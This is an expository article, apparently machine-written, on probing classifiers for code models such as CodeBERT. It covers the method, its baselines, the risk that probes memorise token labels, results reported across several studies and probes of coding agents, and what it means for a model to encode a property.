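# Probing classifiers for neural code models, and how probes memorise their tasks

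## How a probing classifier reads a code model

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger neural network to test whether those activations carry information about some property of the input. The method comes from natural language processing (NLP), where the property was usually grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Researchers only later applied it to code models, which are neural networks that learn from source code. When Karmakar and Robbes wrote *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021), they knew of only one earlier example, a test of whether a model's activations reveal which programming language a snippet is in.

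Code models range from CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter network that turns code in six programming languages into vectors for other tools, to the language models that now write whole programs. Scores on practical tasks don't make clear what such a model has learned. A model could get the same bug-finding score by tracking how values move through a program or by picking up on words that buggy files tend to contain. Probes let researchers ask narrower questions, but a probe can score highly merely by learning which label goes with which token, which is unusually easy in source code.

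### From source text to vectors

The first thing a compiler does with a program is to cut it into tokens. The Python line `total = total + 1` has five of them: two names, an equals sign, a plus sign and a number. A token in this sense is one occurrence in the text, while its form is its spelling, which all its occurrences share. The line therefore has five tokens but only four token forms, because `total` appears twice. (NLP researchers call the form a "word type", an awkward name in programming, where `int` and `float` are types.)

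Code models usually split code into smaller pieces than compilers do. Programmers can always invent new names, so no fixed vocabulary could list them all. The models instead split rare names into subtokens, which are pieces that recur across many names. A common method is byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of characters or pieces. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) gives the example of `getStatus`, which becomes two subtokens, `get` and `Status`.

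The models in question are nearly all transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer begins by looking up a starting vector for each subtoken, which depends on the subtoken and in many models on its position as well. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Within each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second module, a multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the process as a running sum. If h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the outputs of that layer's two modules, then, leaving out some rescaling,

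h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

The model computes one vector per subtoken per layer. These vectors are its representations, and a probe receives nothing else. Attention mixes in information from the surrounding text, so two occurrences of `total` get different vectors, and a vector may hold more than the spelling of its subtoken. CodeBERT uses the text on both sides of a subtoken, while GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, use only the text before it.

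### The procedure

A researcher first picks a property and collects labelled examples of it. Source code is much easier to label than English because a program has an unambiguous parse and existing tools can do the labelling. Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses*, ran Python's own tokenizer over a body of code to label each token with one of 44 classes, such as EQUAL for `=`. Karmakar and Robbes took labels from abstract syntax trees, the trees a parser builds from a program, and used an off-the-shelf tool to compute each method's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Other labels come from editing the code. Troshin and Chirkova inserted a print statement at a random point after a variable's declaration and labelled the example by whether the variable was still in scope there.

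The next step is to run the code model on every example and store its vectors. This requires access to the activations, so people outside the company that built a model can probe it only if its weights are open. Large models are also harder to probe. Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023) stayed with small models partly because, as they wrote in a later version of their study, *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, extracting activations from several models as large as GPT-4 was infeasible. Even a small model with twelve layers can produce 9,984 activations per token, from a starting vector and one vector per layer, each with 768 numbers.

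The code model stays frozen while the probe is trained, so only the probe's weights change. If training also changed the model, a good result would show what the model can be taught rather than what it had already learned. For tasks on whole snippets, however, such as spotting security defects, Sharma and colleagues first trained the models on the task itself, then froze and probed them. Those probes measure the retrained models, so their scores are not evidence about the original models.

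There is also a mismatch to settle between labels and vectors. The tokenizer labels `getStatus` as one token, while the model has computed two vectors for it. The usual remedy is to average: with k subtokens, the token's vector is

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_k) / k.

To probe a property of a whole program, Troshin and Chirkova averaged the vectors of all the subtokens in the snippet. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) applies the same averaging to more recent code models, but to compare snippets rather than to train a probe. The alternative is to use a single token's vector to represent the whole snippet. In *INSPECT*, their much larger second study, Karmakar and Robbes (2023) mostly used the special summary token that models like CodeBERT place at the start of the input. In a GPT-style model, the natural choice is the last token, because only that position can attend to all the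 others.

Once each example has a vector and a label, the researcher trains the probe on some of the examples and tests it on others. *INSPECT* used 10,000 Java methods for each task and split them 60-20-20 into a training set, a validation set for tuning the probe's settings, and a test set. Probing takes little compute by the standards of the field. Karmakar and Robbes put the time for one task on eight code models at about six hours on a single graphics card.

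Researchers normally train a separate probe on each layer, and often do this for several models. Karmakar and Robbes borrow a comparison of probes to thermometers that take readings at many points of the same body at once. In their first study, they cared more about differences between models than about any single accuracy score. Picking the best layer after seeing the results can make a result look better than it is, so Troshin and Chirkova divided their data into four parts, chose the layer using the first, and reported the average over the other three.

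### Linear and multilayer probes

The simplest probe in common use is linear. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix A, which has one row per label, and adds a vector of offsets b, giving each label a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b).

Training adjusts A and b to give the correct labels high probability. The probe can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in h, so it cannot, for example, detect when exactly one of two activations is high.

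A multilayer probe can do that. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons of one and two hidden layers. Leaving out the offsets, these are

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)) and softmax(W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁h))),

where each W is a matrix of weights and g replaces negative numbers with zero. The difference in size is large. A linear probe for 44 token classes on a single 768-number layer has 33,792 weights. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, it would have 812,000.

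Researchers have disagreed over whether to use linear or non-linear probes. Those who favour linear probes argue that the interesting information is what later computation could easily extract from the representation. However, a model might store a property in a non-linear form, which a linear probe would miss. The choice does not always matter much, as Troshin and Chirkova found that a three-layer perceptron gave similar results on code. But a probe can be too powerful to be useful. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Such a probe would reveal no more about the model than a classifier trained on the source text.

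### What a score is worth

Probes are usually measured by accuracy, the share of test examples they label correctly. An accuracy figure means little unless we know how well a predictor could do without seeing the vectors. If the classes are equally common, random guessing has an expected accuracy of one divided by the number of classes. Karmakar and Robbes balanced the classes in their first study, so chance accuracy was 5% for twenty kinds of syntax-tree node, 10% for ten levels of complexity, 20% for five ranges of code length and 50% for a yes-or-no question about misspelled types. An accuracy of 45% would therefore be fairly strong on the syntax-tree task but worse than chance on the misspelling task.

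When the classes are unequal in size, the better comparison is the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common label. In *INSPECT*, Karmakar and Robbes object that always answering "declared" on Troshin and Chirkova's variable-scope task is right 90% of the time. A probe with 93% accuracy on that task would beat the baseline by only three percentage points.

Both baselines ignore the input, and a stricter comparison uses some of it. For a token's position in the syntax tree, Troshin and Chirkova gave each subtoken its most frequent answer. For the depth of the whole tree, they used a regression on the number of tokens in the snippet, since longer code tends to have deeper trees. Code length can also distort results on other tasks. Karmakar and Robbes considered having their probes predict complexity as a number, but noticed that a model could then score deceptively well by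 predicting high complexity for all long methods. This is partly why they used exact classes instead.

### From a score to a claim about the model

When a probe comfortably beats its baselines, researchers usually draw the conclusion that Karmakar and Robbes state in their first study: if a simple classifier can predict an attribute from the vectors, the model most likely encodes that attribute. This inference needs three premises.

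1. The probe predicts the property on held-out data.
2. The probe is too simple to compute the property itself.
3. Recalling the labels seen in training is not enough to answer the held-out items.

Therefore the representation encodes the property.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement, and the section on what probes have reported about code models gives the measurements.

Premise 2 is the reason for preferring linear probes, and it is plausible for many properties. It is less secure than it looks for whole programs, because the average of a snippet's starting vectors depends largely on how often each subtoken occurs. A linear probe on that average can therefore work rather like a word count, and counts of words such as `if` and `while` partly predict complexity. The section on control tasks, which are copies of a probing task with random labels, covers how much a probe can do by itself.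 The section on objections to control tasks discusses whether probes should have to be simple.

Premise 3 gets the least attention of the three and is the most likely to fail on source code. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example from English: a probe can learn to answer "verb" whenever it is given the vector for "walk", without using the word's role in the sentence. Premise 2 doesn't rule this out, because even the simplest probe can do it. The vector only has to reveal which word it belongs to, and in a transformer the starting vector is one of the terms in the running sum at every layer. An ordinary split into training and test sets doesn't help either, because it separates the examples but not the token forms, so a token such as the equals sign will be in both sets.

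In their first study, Karmakar and Robbes cap the training data at 10,000 examples, on the intuition that a probe can learn general rules from few cases without memorising them. The cap is a weak safeguard for tokens that recur constantly. One task in *INSPECT* guards against memorisation much better. The probe must predict the category of a keyword or symbol, and the tokens in each category are split between training and test, so that `int` and `boolean`, for instance, might appear in training and `float` and `short` only in the test. A probe that had merely learned the label of `int` could not use it to classify `float`.

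The sections on repeated and deterministic tokens and on the token-tagging experiment examine how badly premise 3 fails with an ordinary split. The section on probes of whole programs examines the same failure at a larger scale, where the repeated item is the programming problem. Even when all three premises hold, the word "encodes" is ambiguous, because different authors use it for quite different things. A representation can contain information that the model never uses, as Barez and colleagues stress, and the section on what it means for a property to be encoded discusses this distinction.

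## What probes have reported about code models

Karmakar and Robbes reported the first broad results in 2021. They probed four models on four tasks, one for each kind of property. Surface properties, such as length, need no parsing. Syntactic properties concern the grammatical role of each token. Structural properties concern how the parts of a program fit together, especially the paths that execution can take. Semantic properties concern what the code means. These labels are loose, since the semantic task was to spot misspelled data types, such as `flaot` for `float`, which a spell-checker could do.

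One of the four models, BERT, had learned only from English text. It served as a baseline alongside chance. CodeBERT and the smaller CodeBERTa had learned from code in six languages and its documentation. GraphCodeBERT's training also included the data flow of each program, a graph that links each variable to the places its value comes from. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| | Code length | Syntax-tree node | Cyclomatic complexity | Misspelled type |
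|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| BERT (English) | 76.05 | 89.90 | 42.65 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15 | 89.45 | 41.40 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35 | 92.55 | 40.80 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10 | 85.50 | 46.70 | 97.20 |

BERT came first on length and second on both syntax and complexity, although it had no training on code.

Two larger studies followed. Troshin and Chirkova probed five code models and BERT on eight tasks, with a separate simple baseline for each task. Karmakar and Robbes then expanded their earlier study into INSPECT, a suite of 15 tasks on Java methods, and ran it on eight code models, again with chance and BERT as baselines. The next table gives the INSPECT accuracies for BERT and for the best code model, each at its best layer.

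| Task | Chance | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a keyword or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 (CodeReviewer) |
| Role of an identifier | 25 | 67.8 | 79.5 (CodeBERT) |
| Code length | 20 | 81.3 | 88.5 (CodeReviewer) |
| Misspelled type | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Comparison swapped with assignment | 50 | 65.3 | 83.5 (CodeBERT) |
| Two neighbouring tokens swapped | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 (CodeBERT) |
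| Wrong identifier | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Random wrong keyword | 50 | 62.4 | 64.3 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Wrong keyword of the same category | 50 | 61.5 | 65.0 (CodeT5) |
| Number of different operators | 10 | 20.4 | 24.0 (CodeBERT) |
| Number of different variables | 10 | 22.5 | 33.7 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Number of control structures | 10 | 31.8 | 39.5 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Deepest indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 (CodeBERT) |
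| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 (CodeBERT) |
| Number of execution paths | 10 | 29.0 | 35.4 (GraphCodeBERT) |

### Length and counts

Of the properties in the suite, length depends least on knowledge of code, and all nine models did well on it, with accuracies between 75.2% and 88.5%. The three best, CodeReviewer, PLBART and CodeT5, are all encoder-decoders, which have one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output. GraphCodeBERT scored slightly below BERT, perhaps because training on data flow helps little with counting tokens.

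Counting particular things was much harder. The probes had to predict the number of different operators, different variables or control structures in a method, with ten possible answers each, and even the best model stayed below 40%. Karmakar and Robbes found that, on these tasks and on the complexity tasks, the probes recognised zero much more reliably than any other number. The vectors seem to show whether a method contains something, but only roughly how much of it there is.

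### The grammar of single tokens

Scores on token-level syntax are among the highest in the literature. In the 2021 node-tagging task, the probe used the vector of one token to identify which of 20 kinds of syntax-tree node it belonged to. All four models scored above 85%. GraphCodeBERT scored lowest, and Karmakar and Robbes suspect this is because a single token leaves out the data-flow context that the model had learned to use.

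Troshin and Chirkova represented a token's position in the syntax tree as a path from the root. The path [1, 2, 1], for example, means the root's first child, then that node's second child, then that node's first child. The probe had to choose among the 15 most common paths, and it was wrong 1.1% of the time on PLBART's encoder and 1.3% of the time on CodeT5's. The baseline for this task predicted each subtoken's most frequent path. In a second syntactic task, probes estimated the depth of the whole tree and were off by about 0.8 to 0.9 levels on average. The baseline for depth was a regression on code length.

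The keyword task is INSPECT's nearest equivalent to node tagging, and it puts different tokens in the training and test sets. The best accuracy was 79.2%, and results across the models peaked at the first layer, before much context could have entered the vectors. In another task, probes classified identifiers as names of packages, classes, methods or variables. The models received each identifier without its surrounding code. Java programmers usually capitalise class names and start variable names with a lowercase letter, so spelling alone gives part of the answer.

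### Whole syntax trees

A label for each token says little about whether the model's vectors contain the tree that joins the tokens together. Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, looked for that tree in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. They adapted a method from NLP called a structural probe, which tries to turn distances in the tree into distances between vectors. In a Python loop, for instance, the tokens `for` and `in` hang from the same node, so they are two edges apart. The probe consists of a single matrix B, and the predicted distance between tokens i and j is

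d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts B to bring the predicted distances as close as possible to the true distances, which are the number of edges between each pair of tokens. Wan and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances in Python code. It was 0.85 at CodeBERT's fifth layer and 0.86 at GraphCodeBERT's, compared with 0.60 for their baseline, CodeBERT's starting vectors.

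They also built trees without training a probe at all. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, they measured how different the model's vectors or attention patterns were. They split the code at the largest difference, then split each half in the same way until only single tokens remained. To score the result they used F1, which combines the share of predicted tree parts that are correct with the share of true parts that the method finds. The baselines were random trees, balanced trees, trees that always branch to one side, and trees built from CodeBERT's starting vectors:

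| Source of the tree | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 16.79 |
| Random | 16.93 |
| Left-branching | 18.49 |
| CodeBERT's starting vectors | 19.13 |
| Right-branching | 26.36 |
| CodeBERT | 45.37 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.34 |

This method has no probe that could have memorised labels. However, Wan and colleagues reported the best results from several distance measures, layers and attention heads, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The best trees came from attention rather than from the vectors. In a separate analysis, they looked at pairs of non-adjacent tokens with an attention weight above 0.3. In the head that best matched the syntax tree, 67.25% of these pairs shared a parent. They compared this measure across heads and layers, but not with an untrained model.

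Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, objected that Wan and colleagues had compared unlabelled binary trees with real syntax trees, using a score that was partly random. They tried to recover the full tree, including the names of its nodes. Their method first rewrites the tree as a few lists. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, it records the height and label of the lowest node above both. Only the ranking of the heights matters, because the highest node marks the first split of the code and the lower ones mark later splits. Another list holds labels for nodes with a single token beneath them.

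The probe projects each 768-number vector onto a smaller space, usually of 128 dimensions. The squared distance between two neighbours' projected vectors predicts the height of the node above them, and the difference between the vectors predicts its label. A node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token all match. The study used 20,000 training snippets in each of three languages. F1 scores at each model's best layer were:

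| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's starting vectors | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
| RoBERTa (English) | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
| CodeT5 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CodeBERT | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |

The first two rows are the baselines. The model with random layers keeps CodeBERT's starting vectors but mixes in context through untrained layers. Trained models scored far higher than both baselines in all three languages. The tree information took up relatively few dimensions. The probe worked best with 64 to 128 dimensions and did worse with nearly all 768. For every model, the best results came from the middle layers.

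### Control flow and data flow

The models did much worse on structural properties. All four models tested in 2021 scored between 41% and 47% on cyclomatic complexity, and the best score in INSPECT was 39.5%. Six of the eight code models in INSPECT did worse than BERT on both cyclomatic complexity and indentation depth. Estimating the number of execution paths is harder in principle, because that number can grow much faster than complexity. Karmakar and Robbes were surprised that the code models compared slightly better with BERT on this task.

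Results were better for data flow. Troshin and Chirkova had the probe decide, for pairs of tokens, whether a value passed directly from one to the other, whether one was computed from the other, or whether there was no link. The error was 16.1% with CodeT5 and 16.7% with PLBART. The baseline chose the most frequent answer for each pair of tokens. GraphCodeBERT did best, as one would expect, since it was trained to predict such links.

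This was also the only task on which a multilayer probe clearly beat the linear one. The probe receives the two tokens' vectors side by side. A linear probe can only score each vector separately and add the scores, so it cannot check whether the two vectors match. Its errors may therefore be due as much to the probe as to the model.

### Errors and meaning

The easiest semantic task was spotting a misspelled type, where GraphCodeBERT reached 97.20% accuracy in a 2021 study and 95.9% in INSPECT. In the 2021 study, GraphCodeBERT's probe did better with 100 training examples than BERT's did with 10,000. The models differed more on subtler errors. One INSPECT task swaps two neighbouring tokens, turning `int foo = 4;` into `int = foo 4;`. CodeBERT reached 71.2% on this task and GraphCodeBERT 69.4%, but no other model got above 54.8%, and guessing gives 50%. But when the error was a random wrong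 keyword, the best code model beat BERT by less than two percentage points.

Troshin and Chirkova reported much higher scores on properties of variables. CodeT5 scored 98.6% on whether a variable was still in scope and 95.4% on whether the wrong variable had been used in a given place. PLBART scored 92.0% on the second task. On INSPECT's very similar wrong-identifier task, CodeT5 scored only 62.2% and PLBART 50.5%. A likely reason is that Troshin and Chirkova gave the probe the vectors of the suspicious variable itself, while INSPECT gave it one summary vector for the whole method. The data sets also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is still a reason not to treat either score as a measure of what the model has learned about variables in general.

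In another task, the researchers replaced every occurrence of a variable's name with `var`, and the probe predicted which of 15 common names was the original. It was right 83.8% of the time with CodeT5. The baseline for this task and the misused-variable task was a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is how often each subtoken occurs in the code.

The same kind of baseline came close to the models on the two remaining tasks. The first was meant to test semantic equivalence, or whether programs that look alike also compute the same thing. Troshin and Chirkova took 934 Python answers to one programming contest problem, 550 of them correct. The probe had to tell the correct programs from the wrong ones, and had an error rate of 22.5% to 26.8%, depending on the version of PLBART or CodeT5. In the second task, it had to predict whether programmers had rated a piece of code as readable, and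 had an error rate of 21.6% to 24.7%.

Troshin and Chirkova conclude that the models contain basic properties of code but lack a deeper semantic understanding. The first claim has more support than the second. The readability data set had only 200 examples, so each of its four parts had 50, and one extra mistake in a part would lower the accuracy on that part by two percentage points. With so little data, a probe might do badly even if the model contained the information.

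Troshin and Chirkova repeated the tasks with PLBART and BERT on altered code to find out which parts of the code the probes' success depended on. They masked the punctuation, masked the keywords, or renamed the identifiers to `var1`, `var2` and so on. Masking punctuation reduced performance the most on almost every task and brought PLBART down to about BERT's level or below. Masking keywords made little difference, and renaming identifiers mainly affected the task of guessing variable names.

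Brackets and semicolons mark much of a program's structure, so this result fits the view that the models track syntax. But code with all its punctuation masked is also unlike anything the models saw in training, which could explain part of the loss. Masking keywords also produces unusual code and did little harm, although a typical method has far fewer keywords than punctuation marks.

The study also tested how further training on practical tasks affected this information in PLBART. Training it to translate Python into Java left the probing results almost unchanged. Training it to predict defects or detect copied code caused the largest losses. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that models trained on those two tasks may rely on spurious features instead of syntax or meaning.

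### Why an English-trained model did so well

Karmakar and Robbes suggested that the code models in their 2021 study had encoded the tested properties less well than expected. They thought this more likely than that BERT had learned about code, for two reasons. BERT's accuracy on code was fairly level across its layers, whereas on English different layers are best for different properties. Every code model also beat BERT at spotting misspelled types.

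In INSPECT, BERT ranked third of nine models on three tasks, and three of the code models (PLBART, JavaBERT and CodeBERTa) did worse than BERT overall. BERT's knowledge of English didn't help it with identifiers, although Karmakar and Robbes had expected it to, since identifiers are mostly made of English words. BERT was competitive on structural tasks instead, because the code models did so poorly on them. Karmakar and Robbes suggest that transformers treat code too much like a plain sequence of words. They also point out that the code models that fell behind BERT had training objectives borrowed from NLP, with nothing specific to code.

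This explanation fits complexity, where every score is low, but not node tagging, where the code models did well. The probe on BERT's vectors was right about 90% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, and the code models scored about the same. A better explanation is that the probe could get most labels from the identity of the token, which BERT's vectors preserve just as CodeBERT's do.

INSPECT's keyword task offers some support for this. When the training and test sets shared no tokens, BERT scored 54.0%, the lowest of the nine models, and trailed the best code model by more than on any other task in the suite. The two tasks use different labels, so this evidence is only suggestive.

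But on whole trees, RoBERTa, an English-trained successor to BERT, came close to CodeT5 in the study by Hernández López and colleagues and beat CodeBERTa on two of the three languages. Token identity can't explain most of this, because the starting vectors already contain it and scored only 0.357 on Python, against RoBERTa's 0.684. Training on English must have added something useful for parsing code, possibly a general tendency to group neighbouring tokens into phrases, which helps with both Python and English. On this measure, English training accounts for most of the improvement over an untrained network, and GraphCodeBERT's training on code adds about seven points more.

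### From finished snippets to coding agents

These studies probed models that are now dated. The largest model that Troshin and Chirkova probed had 400 million parameters, and most had between 100 and 225 million. Karmakar and Robbes also tried GPT-style models, which share the design of most current language models, but left them out because they performed poorly. They couldn't probe Codex, the best-known code generator of the time, because its weights were not public.

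Later researchers probed for what happens when a program runs. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on programs for Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), Silva, Tu and Monperrus report that linear probes on that transformer's vectors recovered the current and future states of a program's execution. They looked for something similar in models working on real software.

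A coding agent is a language model in a loop that lets it read files, edit them and run tests over many steps. Silva and colleagues ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, as agents on 1,231 tasks from two benchmarks of real software problems, SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. They collected 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps, and stored 22.4 million vectors from them. After every edit, they checked four things about the program:

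- whether it parsed or compiled;
- whether it passed all its tests;
- whether it failed fewer tests than at the start;
- whether it failed a test that it had passed at the start.

A linear probe then predicted each answer from the model's vector. Silva and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for predicting whether the code passed all tests reached 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna. The best AUC for predicting whether it failed fewer tests was 0.84. It was hard to predict whether the code parsed on SWE-Bench-Verified, with AUC below 0.60, but more than 92% of the programs there parsed, which left few failures to learn from. On SWE-Bench-Pro, where the agents produced many more programs that failed to parse, AUC rose to 0.78.

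The baseline probe, trained on randomly shuffled labels, scored 0.50. Silva and colleagues also kept all runs on the same task together, in either the training set or the test set. Probes for passing all tests or for failing fewer tests still scored between 0.63 and 0.78 on the benchmark they had not been trained on.

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from the vector at one step, whether the program would pass its tests k steps later. With Laguna on SWE-Bench-Verified, AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current program to about 0.55 at 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52. On SWE-Bench-Pro, it fell from about 0.82 to about 0.65, then to about 0.60. They call how far ahead the probes can predict the "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps.

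"Horizon" may suggest more planning than the data show. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had only two edits. The program 25 steps later may well be unchanged or one edit away, so a probe that read only the present state would still predict the later program's label better than chance. The steep fall in AUC shows that the labels do change, but not how much of the remaining signal concerns edits the agent hasn't made yet. Silva and colleagues caution that their probes don't show whether the agent uses the information.

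The models are far larger than those in the earlier studies, and the programs come from real projects that change as the agent works. Labels for whether a program passes its tests come from running it, whereas most earlier labels came from a parser, a metrics tool or a deliberate change to the text. The section on probes of whole programs discusses other recent work, which probes single programs for correctness, vulnerabilities or data types. From CodeBERT to the coding agents, the middle layers have usually given the best results. Silva and colleagues do not include the English-only baseline from earlier work, so their results cannot show how much of the signal comes from training on code.

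## What it means for a property to be encoded

The claim that a model encodes a property can mean three things. Presence means that the representation contains enough information to determine the property. Extractability means that a simple probe can predict the property from the representation. Use means that the model's later computation depends on the property. A probe score is mainly evidence of extractability, but the word "encodes" can easily suggest presence and use as well.

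Variable scope is a good test case. In languages such as Java, a variable declared inside braces stops existing at the closing brace, so in `{ int count = 5; } print(count);` the print statement is an error. Troshin and Chirkova's probe classified cases like this correctly 98.6% of the time from CodeT5's vectors. This result doesn't show which of the three claims is true of CodeT5 and scope.

### Presence

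Information theory gives presence an exact meaning. The entropy H(T) of a label T is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. A yes-or-no label with equally common answers has an entropy of one bit. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we have seen the representation R. The mutual information between the two is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

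*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues that this is the natural quantity for a probe to estimate, then shows that it has an awkward consequence. Let S be the input text.

1. The model computes R from S. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing can destroy information about a label but never add any, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
2. If no two texts produce the same vectors, the text is in principle recoverable from the vectors. Recovering it is also a form of processing, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

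Therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S), and the representation contains exactly as much information about the property as the text does.

The premise in step 2 is easy to satisfy. There are only countably many texts, while vectors of real numbers form a continuous space, so two texts are very unlikely to get exactly the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues point out that even vectors drawn at random would almost certainly all differ. By this measure, a table that assigned a random vector to every program would contain as much information about syntax as CodeBERT.

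The argument is even more damaging for source code than for English. An English sentence can be ambiguous, so its text may leave some uncertainty about its grammar. A parser computes a program's syntax tree exactly from its text, so H(T | S) = 0 for any syntactic label. Any lossless representation therefore contains all of the program's syntax. It also contains scope, since a compiler works that out from the same text. In this sense, it even contains some properties that no general algorithm can compute, such as whether a program that takes no input ever stops, because the text determines those too.

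Finding that a code model's representation contains syntax is trivial unless the vector has lost information about the program or never received it. A token's starting vector, before any attention, can't reveal what the rest of the program looks like. In a left-to-right model, no vector can contain information about later code, except what the earlier code makes predictable. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, a limit that Pimentel and colleagues set aside, so a single vector can't preserve an arbitrarily long file.

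Pimentel and colleagues also found a gap between the theory and what real probes can do. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from either BERT's vectors or fastText vectors, which ignore context. In English, the initial uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits, which BERT's vectors reduced to 0.23 and fastText's to 0.39. But in six of the eleven languages, the estimated uncertainty was slightly higher with BERT than with fastText. That would be impossible with perfect probes, since BERT's vectors also identify the word and so contain everything that a fixed vector for that word could. They attributed this result to limited training data, which made some of the information hard for the probes to learn to extract.

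### Extractability

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that accounts for this difficulty. Their example is an encrypted message. The ciphertext may determine the sender's plans completely, so its mutual information with the plans is high, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from it.

Their definition begins with a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor takes a representation and gives a probability to every possible label. Its loss on an example is −log of the probability it gave to the correct label. Let H_V(T | R) be the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach when they see R, and H_V(T) the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information is

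I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

The set V must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that seeing R never makes the best prediction worse. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights can all be zero, leaving only the offsets. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

A small example shows how much the choice of V matters. Suppose that two activations are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and that the property is whether exactly one of them is 1. Together the activations determine the property, so their mutual information with it is one bit. A linear probe can do no better than give both answers a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If a later layer computes the property and stores it as a separate activation, the usable information rises to one bit.

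Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to data sets, gives a more careful description: processing makes existing information more usable but creates no new information. The syntax-tree results for CodeBERT are best understood the same way. Its middle layers can't contain more syntax than the source code, but they arrange it so that a small probe recovers about twice as much of the tree as it can from the starting vectors.

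The scope result can be roughly expressed in bits. If 90% of the cases have the answer "declared", as Karmakar and Robbes's objection implies, the label has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A probe that is wrong 1.4% of the time leaves at most 0.11 bits of uncertainty, so its answers carry at least 0.36 bits, about three quarters of the total. A predictor that always answered "declared" would provide no information about the label. Scope is therefore highly extractable from CodeT5's vectors, at least on that data.

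The probe may still be extracting something simpler than scope. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that the nesting depth of brackets is just the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe can therefore read depth from any representation that keeps those two counts. Because a variable usually goes out of scope when a block closes, a probe could do well on the scope task using bracket counts, without any link between a particular variable and its block.

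### Simple probes or the best available

Researchers who want simple probes and those who want the best probe available are partly answering different questions. Pimentel and colleagues wanted to estimate mutual information. A probe's average loss is never lower than the true conditional entropy, apart from sampling error, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (average loss of the probe).

The better the probe, the closer this lower bound comes to the true value. They therefore recommend training the most accurate probe possible, however complex. They also reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes linguistic structure and a probe that has merely learned the task, because there is no difference between the two on the information-theoretic view.

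That is a good argument about whether information is present, but we already know that it is for most syntactic properties of code. It is more useful to ask how easily the information can be extracted, and Pimentel and colleagues largely agree with their opponents on this point. They call for a rigorous measure of ease but leave it to others to develop one. They warn against using the number of layers in the probe, since a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. Later methods measure ease by description length, or measure usable information beyond a baseline, and the section on objections to control tasks covers both.

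Simple probes are easier to justify if the model's own components also read information in a simple way. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the components of transformers do. Attention copies content between positions by multiplying vectors by a matrix, and the output step uses another matrix to turn the last vector into scores for the next token. They prove that if the model reads a property through such a linear map, the information about that property must lie in the same part of the vector space in every context.

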